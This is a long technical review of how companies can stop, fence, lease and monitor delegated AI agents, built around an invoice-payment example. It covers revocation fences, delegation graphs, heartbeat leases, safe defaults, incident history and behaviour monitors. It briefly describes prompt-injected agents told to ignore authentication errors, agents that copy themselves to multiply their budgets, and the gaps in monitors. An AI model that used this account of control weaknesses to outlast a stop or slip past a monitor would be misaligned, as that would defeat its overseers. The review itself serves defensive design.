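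| Controls | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Went through both times |
| Grant retired, no fence | 1 | Went through |
| Grant retired and fence installed | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process that had opened the records before the stop | 1 | Refused |

The cases differed only in their controls, so the comparison shows that the fence stopped the action. The last row matters in practice because a gateway that uses a saved copy of its permissions might not detect a stop. In this design, every process must reload the current records before it acts.

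The other ten cases covered the verdicts and the record-keeping. The program returned "indeterminate" in both cases where evidence was missing, and "not quiescent" for an unfinished job and for a message in transit. A separately written checker matched all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation, even though they had recalculated the checksums.

These results show that the program follows its own rules. They don't give a failure rate, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and knew what should happen in each. The "effects" were entries in a local file, and the tests used no real bank, mail server or remote agent.

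### Services that have no fence

Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "quiescent," provided that certain assumptions hold. Those that matter most for an ordinary company are:

- The company has a complete list of the services that work under the grant can reach.
- Every action with an effect passes through a fence at one of those services.
- Each piece of work carries a correct record of the grant it relies on.
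- Fences and records survive a crash.

Leaving a service off the company's list is more dangerous than listing one that has no fence. The program returns "indeterminate" for a listed service without a fence, which at least warns the operator. If a service is not listed, nothing in the records reveals the gap, and the program may return "quiescent" while payments continue through that service.

Some services give a company no way to confirm that cancelled work has stopped. Two suppliers' agents might both acknowledge a cancellation and then go silent, even though one has stopped and the other will place an order tomorrow. The company receives the same messages from both, so it can't use them to tell which agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang conclude that a service has to offer at least one reliable sign, such as a fence, a status query, an enforced expiry or a final receipt.

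Many outside services probably fall short of this, but the company can keep control of the last step. If a supplier's agent can prepare an order but needs confirmation from the company's own gateway to place it, the company can stop the order by having the gateway refuse confirmation, whatever the supplier's agent does. Where the company cannot arrange this, it should delegate only tasks whose completion after a stop would be acceptable.

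A service that stays offline can also delay the verdict indefinitely. In an emergency, the other services should install their fences immediately, without waiting for it.

### A subagent with two parents

Suppose the company adds a second orchestrator for staff expenses, and both orchestrators delegate to the same subagent, which checks bank details before a payment. The clerk wants to stop the invoice work. Stopping everything below the invoice orchestrator would also stop the shared subagent, and staff expenses would go unpaid. But if the company leaves the subagent running, it might finish the invoice work using the authority it holds for expenses.

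Zhu and Wang treat each job separately. Every job records the grant it actually uses. When the company retires the invoice grant, a job under it may continue only if another current grant covers exactly the same action, and only after a fresh authorization switches the job to that grant in a single step. A supplier payment would not qualify, because the expenses grant doesn't cover it. If a job needs two grants at once, such as one from finance and one from legal, retiring either grant ends the job.

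Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, start from the delegations between agents. They draw the agents as a network in which each link is one delegation, and an agent has authority as long as some unbroken path leads to it from an original grant. Removing a link should then affect only the agents that have no other path:

agents that lose authority = agents with a path before the removal − agents with a path after it

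The shared subagent and any agents below it keep running after the invoice orchestrator's link to the subagent is removed, because the subagent is still linked to the expenses orchestrator. They all lose their authority once the expenses orchestrator withdraws its link too.

If a company withdraws both links at once, a program that checks each removal separately will wrongly report that no agent loses authority, because the other link is still in place during each check. The program has to remove both links before it looks for paths. When Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four links in random networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. Companies withdraw several links together mainly during incidents, when this mistake would do the most damage.

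### How VERA performed

To compare VERA with cruder methods, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of these combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. The researchers then replayed the recorded delegations and withdrew links one at a time.

In 320 of the 1,960 withdrawals, the agent at the end of the link had another parent. VERA kept that agent running every time, while stopping the whole subtree always shut it down. Overall, stopping the subtree removed exactly the right agents in 36 percent of withdrawals. A cascade limited to one organization's records was right in 49 percent and failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another organization should also have lost authority.

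Liu and colleagues define the right answer by the same rule that VERA applies, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The 20 repeats were also nearly identical, so the 320 withdrawals represent far fewer distinct situations. The results for the cruder methods are more informative, and suggest that shared agents are common enough for a subtree stop to interrupt other work regularly, at least in workflows like these. Liu and colleagues also examined published LangGraph applications. In the 18 workflow graphs without loops, a subtree stop would have removed the wrong set of agents for 55 percent of links. However, those graphs show the order in which steps run, which may differ from who has given authority to whom.

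VERA is fast enough for an emergency. In a network of 2,000 agents, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to work out which agents lose authority and just under half a second to verify the digital signatures that prove it. A service does this work once per revocation, not on every call.

But VERA decides only who should lose authority. Liu and colleagues don't explain how each service learns of that decision, and VERA doesn't deal with queued payments or half-finished operations. It also assumes that one surviving parent is enough for a subagent to keep its authority, which would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from two departments. VERA is also unsuitable when the shared subagent is itself the problem, such as when it has taken in a hostile document and should stop regardless of how many parents it has.

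### Restricting agents below a suspect one

Early in an incident, the company may suspect the orchestrator without being sure enough to revoke anything. The subagents' tokens are still valid, so a service that checks only the token will keep accepting their calls. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose that the service should also consider the condition of the agents above the caller. (Asadullah Khan, the first author, is not the Sajjad Khan who tested agent frameworks.)

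In Khan and Syed's design, when a monitor reports that an agent looks compromised or unreliable, a policy service puts the affected branch of work into one of three modes. In normal mode, the agents keep the permissions they received. Restricted mode removes some of those permissions. The strictest mode, called jail, allows only a short list of harmless operations, or none. In every mode, an agent can do only what its original delegation allowed.

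If a monitor flagged the invoice orchestrator, its subagents might still read purchase orders but lose the ability to queue payments. Expenses work would continue, even in the subagent that the invoice and expenses orchestrators share, because restrictions apply to each request according to its branch. Warnings can also pass from a subagent to its orchestrator. If a subagent reads a credit note that contains hostile instructions, the policy service can restrict what the orchestrator does with that subagent's results without restricting the orchestrator's other work.

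A false alarm is less disruptive with this design because subagents can go back to normal as soon as the warning clears, without new tokens. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need for a full revocation. However, the design depends heavily on the monitor. By default, the policy service refuses a request when a report it needs is missing or out of date, so a broken monitor can halt legitimate payments.

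Khan and Syed support the proposal with definitions and worked examples but have not measured how it performs. The proposal applies only to new requests and does not cancel operations in progress, so the payment queue would still need its own fence. Jail mode is only a set of permissions, so an agent with a command shell still needs a real sandbox.

### Agents that copy or replace themselves

So far, we have assumed that the company has a fixed set of agents to stop. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that rewrite their own code, start copies of themselves or go back to an earlier version. In the paper's example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units produces two modified successors. If each inherits the full permission, they can spend 200 units between them.

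Few invoice agents rewrite themselves, but ordinary hosting can cause the same problem. A cloud service may start a second copy of a busy subagent, and software updates often start the new version before shutting down the old one.

Copies also make it harder to revoke permissions. A copy that is offline during a stop may come back later with a saved permission. Restoring an old version from a backup can revive permissions that the company has since withdrawn. If a crash interrupts an update, the old and new versions may both stay active.

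Zhu and Wang propose treating every copy and every version as a new agent with its own number, even when the code is identical. Copies divide what remains of the original's budget. An update turns the old version off and the new one on in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both active. Services check an agent's ancestry each time it tries to act, so a returning copy fails at its next attempt even if it never received the revocation. A restored version gets a new number and does not recover the old permission or the money already spent.

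In tests, their program made the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 scenarios and passed 16 tests that simulated a crash. It also handled one modified agent from each of two public self-modifying systems. As with their other protocol, the guarantee covers only actions that pass through a checking service.

### How precise should a stop be?

The case for stopping everything is strong when the company is losing money quickly. At the earlier loss rate of $400 a second, a minute spent working out which delegation to withdraw costs $24,000. A full stop that interrupts other work worth $1,000 an hour would take 24 hours to cost as much.

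A narrower stop can also save time, however. The clerk in that example takes four minutes to decide, and may be slower partly because they are reluctant to interrupt other people's work. If a narrower stop led the clerk to act a minute sooner, it would save the same $24,000. Staff who know that the button stops everyone's agents will probably hesitate longer, especially after a few false alarms.

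For most incidents, the grant seems to be the right level to stop at. The clerk can see that invoice payments are going wrong but probably can't tell which subagent or link is responsible. Retiring the invoice grant and fencing it at the ledger, the mail server and the payment queue doesn't require knowing that, and expenses work can continue. The fences can be in place within seconds if the company has prepared them.

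The preparation takes the most work. Every call has to carry its grant number through every subagent and queue, and each service has to check that number. Many commercial ledgers and mail servers may have no place for it, but a tool gateway can check the calls that pass through it. If the records are wrong, a precise stop can miss a subagent without anyone noticing.

A company should therefore also have a broad stop that does not depend on those records, with a switch at each of the three services that makes it refuse all agents. The switch must also cover the release program. A small company with no shared subagents may need nothing more. A company with many shared agents can use the broad stop when it doesn't know which grant is at fault, then use VERA's method to work out which agents it can safely bring back.

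When the invoice work restarts, the company should issue a new grant, version 8, and leave version 7 retired. If it reactivated version 7, a payment instruction left over from before the stop would become valid again.

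## What should happen by default when the stop fires or a signal is lost?

Revocations and fences work only if a message reaches the service that has to refuse the agent's calls. If a network fault or an overloaded identity provider delays the message, the agent keeps running. Railway engineers solved a similar problem in the nineteenth century with brakes that apply automatically when the signal is lost.

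### The railway air brake

On the earliest air-braked trains, the driver sent compressed air through a pipe to the brakes on each car. If a hose burst or a coupling broke, the air escaped and the cars behind the break had no brakes. In 1872, George Westinghouse reversed the arrangement. The pipe stays full of compressed air while the train runs, and each car carries its own tank of air. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the tank press the brakes against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets the air out, so if a train breaks in two, both halves stop.

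Engineers call a shutdown design de-energize-to-trip when the equipment needs a steady supply of air, current or signal to keep running and shuts down if that supply is lost. A stop message to an agent is energize-to-trip, because it works only if it arrives.

A stopped agent has to stay stopped, as does a parked train. Air brakes alone can't hold a train indefinitely, because the air leaks out over hours. In July 2013, an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Firefighters had shut down the locomotive after a fire, its brakes had slowly lost air, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. A payment queue that releases held payments after a day without an answer would fail in much the same way.

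### From air pressure to leases

With a lease, an agent may act only while it keeps receiving fresh proof of permission. The company stops the agent by not renewing the lease, and a cut cable or a crashed server also stops it.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, builds leases from heartbeats, which here are short signed messages that a parent agent issues at regular intervals. In the accounts-payable example, the scheme would work as follows:

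1. Every 10 seconds, the orchestrator signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current 10-second interval.
2. Each subagent attaches the latest heartbeat to its tool calls and adds its own signature.
3. The receiving service checks both signatures and confirms that the subagent's credential belongs to this orchestrator.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's interval number with its own clock, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is too old.

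The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the orchestrator's public key, so it can enforce the limit even when it has lost contact with the rest of the company's network.

A heartbeat shows only that the signer is still running. An orchestrator that is mistakenly paying credit notes as invoices will keep issuing heartbeats until someone stops it. An attacker who copies the signing key can forge them indefinitely, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and using ordinary revocation if the key leaks. It seems safer for a company to have a small, separate program sign the heartbeats, with a switch that staff can turn off. I will call any program that keeps leases from expiring a permission service.

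### How long a cut-off agent can still act

Suppose the service accepts heartbeats from the current interval and the three before it, a maximum age of 30 seconds. The orchestrator signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00, and an operator stops the orchestrator a moment later. The service accepts that heartbeat until its clock reads 12:00:40, so the subagents can act for another 40 seconds. If the operator had stopped the orchestrator just before 12:00:10, the subagents would have had only 30 seconds.

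If the service's clock is one second slow, it reads 12:00:40 one second late. The company may also add a grace period to ride out short interruptions. In the worst case, the subagents can act for

maximum age + interval + clock error + grace period = 30 + 10 + 1 + 0 = 41 seconds

A grace period of two intervals would raise this to 61 seconds. A fast clock shortens the time, and a clock that is 30 seconds fast also blocks healthy agents. As with a fence, payments that a service has already accepted can still go out.

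An agent making 20 calls a second can make 820 calls in 41 seconds, compared with 40 under the two-second push message described earlier. A lease therefore works best as a backup for when the push fails. Shorter lease settings let fewer calls through but cause more false refusals. Deochake simulated 100 agents on a network that lost 10 percent of heartbeats. Services wrongly refused 0.15 percent of attempts when the maximum heartbeat age was 30 seconds, and 1.11 percent when it was 10 seconds. Sending each heartbeat by two independent routes cut the rate at the 30-second setting to 0.01 percent.

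Giving agents heartbeats signed in advance also helps with lost messages, but it delays the stop. By the arithmetic above, three heartbeats for future intervals would let a subagent act for 70 seconds instead of 40.

### What Deochake measured

| Test | Limit | Time until refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second interval, 6-second maximum age | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| 10-second interval, 30-second maximum age | 40 s | 39.2 s |
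| Subagent of a subagent | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| Five agents using GPT-4o-mini | 20 s | 11.9 s |
| 49 agents in four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |

The third result slightly exceeds its limit, so a company should leave some margin. In the test with five agents, they made 48 more calls after Deochake killed the orchestrator, then stopped making calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. In another test, an agent received hostile text with instructions to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying after its heartbeat expired, but the services refused all ten attempts.

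Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over ordinary tokens, but this compares 40 seconds with one hour. Against the 15-minute tokens in the accounts-payable example, the improvement is about 22-fold. The method added only 0.71 percent extra time across five tasks with real agents.

Deochake gives the underlying token a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat limits access. This could be dangerous in a partial installation, where a service that hasn't been updated to check heartbeats would accept a stopped agent's token until it expired. The accounts-payable company should keep its 15-minute tokens and add heartbeats to them.

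### Pausing an agent on its own machine

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, applies leases to agents that launch simulations on supercomputers. The system is a product of Metere's own company, Enclawed. A supervisor program starts each agent and sends signed heartbeats to a group of servers called coordinators, which vote on renewing its lease. The supervisor works out when the lease ends:

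expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + lease length − safety margin

It takes both times from its own clock, so a difference between two machines' clocks does not matter. The lease also ends on the agent's machine before it ends on any coordinator.

When the lease lapses, the supervisor pauses the agent and every program the agent has started, and resumes them when the lease returns. The supervisor kills them if the hardware device that holds the machine's signing key reports tampering. In one test with 16 agents, Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to renew the 10-second leases. All 16 paused within 7.9 seconds and resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

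A supervisor can halt work that makes no outside calls, which a check at the receiving service cannot. But for payments, the receiving service is the better place to check, because it can refuse a copied credential no matter which machine sends it.

Pausing suits a simulation, which can continue an hour later from the same point. It suits payments less well, because a clerk may pay an urgent invoice by hand during the pause and the agent may pay it again when it resumes.

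### The safe state of a business process

For the pressurized tank, the safe state is a closed valve. A business process has several candidates, and each leaves a different problem.

| Default | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all calls | Simple to build and test | Leaves transactions half-finished |
| Allow reads only | Staff can still use the agent to look things up | A hijacked agent can go on collecting confidential data |
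| Hold actions for a person | Keeps useful work | The queue can grow faster than people can check it |
| Finish the current transaction | Leaves records consistent | May complete the very action that prompted the stop |

Allowing reads requires someone to decide which calls count as reads. A request that only fetches a web page can still carry confidential data out in its URL, so the gateway should allow named lookups in the company's own systems and refuse general web access.

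Holding actions for review works only if people can check them as fast as they arrive. If one call in 40 is a payment, the eight subagents propose 30 payments a minute. A clerk who takes two minutes to check each payment needs an hour to review one minute of the agents' work. The company should therefore hold actions already in progress and refuse new ones.

Sometimes the right default is to finish a transaction, as when a transfer has left one account but not reached the other. The agent shouldn't finish it, since the agent may be what went wrong. A small conventional program with its own credential can do it instead, using a fixed list of permitted steps and a time limit.

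Metere's rules combine several of these options. A program can ask its supervisor before taking a step. The supervisor always allows a reversible step, but allows an irreversible one only under a current lease. Asking first lets the program stop at a clean point instead of being paused in the middle of writing a file. An office could use the same distinction, though it would have to classify each tool itself, for example by marking sending an email as irreversible and saving a draft as reversible.

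### A payment stopped halfway

Suppose a subagent is paying an $800 invoice through a payment provider. It has reserved the money and marked the invoice as paid in the ledger, but the stop fires just before it captures the money, the step that sends it to the supplier.

If the company refuses all calls, the $800 stays reserved until the provider releases it, often days later. The supplier remains unpaid, and the ledger shows the invoice as settled. Allowing reads has the same result but makes it easier to investigate. Finishing the payment makes the ledger correct but pays the supplier even if this invoice was the mistake. Holding the capture lets a clerk decide, as long as they do so before the reservation expires.

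For most invoices, holding the payment is the best choice because a supplier can usually wait a day, while recovering a mistaken payment depends on the supplier's cooperation. If nobody decides within one working day, a program can release the reservation and correct the ledger.

If the subagent updated the ledger only after capturing the payment, a stop between the two steps would make a paid invoice look unpaid, and someone might pay it twice. Marking the invoice "payment pending" before reserving the money avoids both errors, because anyone who sees the mark knows to check with the provider.

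The company also has to confirm that it can still stop the capture. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that a system may check a token when it prepares an operation but not again when it commits the operation. If the provider captures reserved money automatically, revoking the subagent's token after the reservation will not keep the $800 in the account. The company would have to turn off automatic capture or cancel the reservation.

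If the stop cuts off the reply to a capture request, someone has to ask the provider whether the payment went through before retrying or correcting anything.

### Compensation

Releasing the reservation and correcting the ledger are examples of compensation, a separate action that reverses an earlier one. Compensation leaves the original action on record, unlike restoring a backup. A refund, for example, adds a second transaction, and the company may still lose a fee or have to explain itself to the supplier.

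Compensation also requires calls, so a stop that refuses every call will block it. The program that compensates needs its own credential and limits. It should undo steps in reverse order, with a unique key for each reversal so that a retry does not refund the same payment twice.

Automatic compensation can also do damage after a spurious trip. If the program cancelled 500 valid payments because a network cable came loose, the cancellations would do more harm than the original fault. Releasing an unused reservation is low-risk enough to automate after a delay, but a person should approve refunds and messages to suppliers. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, have no compensation.

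### The case against refusing by default

With leases, every agent constantly depends on the permission service. At Deochake's recommended settings, healthy agents freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats. An operations manager could reasonably object that a brief fault in one small program can now halt agents in every department.

The shutdown equipment can also cause false stops. In Metere's early tests, 16 agents started at once and each tried to take control of the same security device. The device's responses got lost, and all 16 agents halted although nobody had tampered with anything. In another run, the system promoted a machine to coordinator before it was ready, and the whole group stopped. Metere fixed both faults, but a company that builds its own lease system should expect to find faults in it as well.

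The effect on staff may do more harm than the lost hours. Suppose that each year the permission service has six outages long enough to stop the agents, and there is one real emergency. Six of every seven stops are then false. Staff will learn to treat a stop as a technical nuisance, and someone will eventually extend the lease to a day or give the agents a permanent password. The lease would then give no protection in the real emergency.

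Deochake replies that letting calls through when the system cannot check them is worse where an agent can do irreversible harm. This is convincing for payments but much less so for an agent that looks up delivery dates, so the company should not apply one default to everything.

### Different defaults for different tools

A single heartbeat can support several defaults, because each service can set its own maximum age. The accounts-payable company might choose these settings, with a 10-second interval and accurate clocks:

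| Tool | Maximum age | Longest use without new heartbeats | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payments | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | Refuse |
| Email to suppliers | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | Save as drafts |
| Ledger entries | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 10 seconds | Save as proposals for a clerk |
| Looking up purchase orders | 1 hour | 1 hour 10 seconds | Refuse |

With these settings, a five-minute outage would delay payments and emails without interrupting the rest of the work. However, a service cannot tell a lost heartbeat from a deliberate stop, so if an administrator stops the agents and the push message fails, the agents could keep looking up purchase orders for an hour. An hour of continued access may be acceptable for purchase orders, but probably not for suppliers' bank details.

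Redundancy reduces false stops only if the system can keep running when one server fails. When Metere shut down one of four coordinators, the others kept renewing leases and no process paused. With only two or three coordinators, Metere's voting rules require all of them, so a single crash stops everything.

Staff also need a way to do urgent work by hand. The accounts department might list the payments that cannot wait, such as taxes and wages, and give two people logins to the bank's website that don't depend on the permission service. They should practice making payments this way, because they may find a problem such as a payment limit that is too low. If staff sometimes need to bypass the lease, the company can provide a bypass that covers one tool, leaves a record and ends after an hour, which is safer than the permanent password they might otherwise create.

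### Losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An agent can also stop because its model becomes unavailable. On Friday, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

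An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Customers had even less time to prepare. Fortune (2026) describes many of Europe's largest companies as collateral damage in the dispute, and for most of them the order came late on a Friday night. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

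If the accounts-payable company had relied on Fable 5, a shutdown procedure that needed the agent to clean up its half-finished payments would have failed because the model was unavailable. The programs that finish or compensate transactions must therefore work without a model.

The outage also lasted 19 days, far longer than a payment reservation would hold or a clerk would wait. At the company's usual $150,000 a day, $1.8 million of invoices would have gone unpaid over the 12 weekdays from 15 to 30 June, so paying a few urgent bills by hand would not have been enough.

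Anthropic's other models were still running, so the company could switch to one of them, but a harness that switches automatically gives an untested model the old agent's permissions. Earlier tests showed that models differ in how they respond to stop instructions and how often they start actions in parallel. The company should choose a replacement in advance and test it on its own invoices. Until the replacement has been tested, it can prepare payments for a clerk to release.

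Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to find out which models their suppliers' products depend on and whether those suppliers have tested fallbacks. Further withdrawals are possible. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills in the US Congress, including one from July that would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

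### Conditions for restart

Agents can often resume automatically after a short loss of signal, as Metere's supervisors do when a lease returns. But if the device on a machine has reported tampering, the machine won't restart until a person clears the alarm. A business system can make the same distinction if its permission service permanently records every deliberate stop. Without that record, a service that crashed during an emergency might resume renewing leases when it restarts.

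In Deochake's design, a stopped subagent regains access as soon as it receives a new heartbeat from its parent, so restarting the orchestrator with its old key could reactivate all eight subagents and resume whatever they were doing. If the company gives the restarted orchestrator a new key, the old subagents stay locked out, because each subagent's credential works only with its parent's original key.

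After a deliberate stop, or a loss of signal that interrupted payments, the company should restart only when the following conditions hold:

- Someone has found the cause and removed it, or has removed the agent's access to the tool involved.
- Staff have checked every half-finished payment with the provider and have completed it, cancelled it or taken it over.
- A program has compared held actions with the current records and discarded any that staff have since done by hand.
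- The agents have new permissions, and the limits take account of money they have already spent, as Zhu and Wang require for agents restored from a backup.
- The stop still works, including any part that someone bypassed during the outage.

The company can then start one subagent with a low payment limit and let a clerk check its first payments before starting the other seven. This also avoids a rush of renewal requests, which could overload the permission service and stop all the agents again.

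## What should trigger a stop, and who may order it?

Leases and heartbeats detect a missing signal. In many incidents, though, every signal arrives on time while the agent does the wrong work. A fixed limit, a monitor that checks the agent's behavior, or a person then has to detect the problem and trigger the stop. In August 2012, the stock-trading firm Knight Capital had limits, warning messages and experienced staff, but still lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading.

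### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched it on. The function no longer had a working counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. On 1 August, 212 customer orders set it off, and the server sent child orders without stopping. The child orders produced 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and short positions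 of about $3.15 billion.

Starting at about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, the account passed $2 million in less than a second.

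Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing ones came from. The router stayed connected while technicians looked for the fault. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so incoming orders triggered the old function there too.

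Knight reasonably suspected the new code, but the repair could only work if that diagnosis was right. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and the SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A company that rewrites an agent's prompt while the agent is still making payments takes a similar risk.

### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the whole firm. They must also block orders outside set price or size limits and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement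 action under the rule.

Before the incident, Knight had reviewed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company reviewing an agent's limits should therefore start from possible failures and ask which limit would stop each one.

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do. But cancelling open orders would not have reversed Knight's completed trades, so a kill function also needs automatic limits that act before it does.

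### Fixed limits

A tool gateway can compare a number with a threshold on every call and trigger a stop without waiting for a person. In the earlier example of credit notes paid as invoices, the company loses $400 a second, so a limit of $5,000 in any one minute would stop the subagents after 12.5 seconds.

The same limit misses slow faults. One mistaken $800 payment every hour would cost $128,000 over 20 eight-hour days without tripping it. The daily limit of $200,000 would miss them too, because these payments would add only $6,400 to the usual $150,000 a day.

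False alarms come from unusual but legitimate work. A single invoice for $6,000 would trip the one-minute limit, so the company might send large invoices to a clerk instead. It can estimate how many false alarms to expect by testing the proposed limit on last year's payments.

A limit on calls per second catches a runaway loop but misses the credit-note fault, because the subagents make their wrong payments at the ordinary rate. A limit on repeated calls can catch an agent that is stuck. At 2.5 calls a second, a subagent reaches its fifth identical call in 1.6 seconds. But an agent checking whether a long job has finished also repeats the same call, so the counter needs an exception for status checks. The counter would also miss a loop that changes one word in each call.

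### Monitors that judge behavior

Some faults don't show up as an unusual number. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to an outsider, and each of those steps could be part of its normal work. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tries to predict such a sequence before it causes harm.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action is reversible. Twelve rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated." Using 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probability that an agent at each level would move to each other level on its next step. If *P* is the table of these one-step probabilities, then

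chance of a violation within five steps = the entry in *P*⁵ for the agent's current level and "violated"

At the "mild" level, an agent had a 13 percent chance of a violation on the next step and a 46 percent chance within five steps. That five-step chance was 85 percent for communication tasks but below 5 percent for system administration and debugging, so the monitor uses a separate table for each kind of task.

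The test covered 72 further runs, 38 of which contained a violation. All the runs came from Claude Sonnet working on 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Language model that also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
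| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.01 ms |

SafetyDrift gave an average warning of 3.7 steps, or about a second and a half for a subagent that makes 2.5 calls a second. An automatic hold could take effect in that time, but it is too short for a clerk to respond.

The detection figures are less impressive than they look because the type of task predicts violations almost as well as the monitor does. Across the full set of 357 runs, every communication run and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 97 percent of violations and flagged 12 percent of safe runs. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the monitor can tell a harmful email from a harmless one.

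Part of the problem is that the rules define a violation as any irreversible network action after the agent has read sensitive data, and they can't check whether the agent removed that data from its email. An accounts-payable subagent that reads a supplier's bank details and then emails the supplier would probably violate the rules every time.

When faults are rare, even a monitor with a good false-alarm rate can flag far more healthy jobs than faulty ones. If the company ran 1,000 jobs a day and ten went wrong, a monitor with SafetyDrift's rates would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 117 healthy jobs. Because most of its alarms would be false, the monitor should hold only the flagged job for review and leave the other subagents running.

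A language model used as a judge can read the content of an email, but it is slow. If it had to approve every call, its 588-millisecond delay would cut each subagent from 2.5 calls a second to about one. The company could reserve it for calls that are hard to reverse. The judge should see the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, because many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from tests at the UK AI Security Institute.

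### People

People can notice faults that no limit or monitor was designed to catch, such as the unwanted subscription renewal in OpenAI's example.

But people are slow and often don't act. In the earlier example, a clerk needs four minutes to decide, and HSE assumes that even a well-placed operator misses one demand in ten. Perez found that in 340 of 972 AI incidents in which no stop occurred, a stop was available but nobody used it.

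Perez also describes an accident in February 2026, when a man was caught at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone may press such a button, so a lack of permission does not explain the delay.

At a company, staff may also worry about being blamed for lost work. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that incentives work against using a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is hopeless unless the right policies are already in place.

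Comparing the cost of a delay with the cost of a false stop can help set such a policy. If the fault is real, investigating for four minutes while the agents keep running costs the company $96,000. If a stop interrupts work worth $1,000 an hour, pausing the agents for those four minutes costs about $67. The clerk should therefore stop the agents before investigating if the chance that the fault is real is more than about 1 in 1,400. If a false stop took an eight-hour day to clear, it would cost $8,000 and the threshold would rise to 1 in 12. Faster restarts therefore let staff act on weaker evidence.

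A written rule might require clerks to stop payments as soon as they see two wrong ones in ten minutes. Good figures on how often people stop healthy agents are hard to find, so the company should record its own.

### Two out of three

Process plants often fit three sensors and trip when any two agree, an arrangement known as two-out-of-three voting. One faulty sensor can then neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop. If each sensor misses a real fault with probability *m*, and the sensors fail independently, the vote misses a fault when two or three of them do:

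P(missed trip) = 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³

The same formula gives the chance of a spurious trip if *m* is instead each detector's chance of a false alarm. The table assumes that each detector misses 10 percent of faults and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each of 250 working days.

| Rule for tripping | Faults missed | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 12.5 |
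| Any one of three | 0.1% | 36 |
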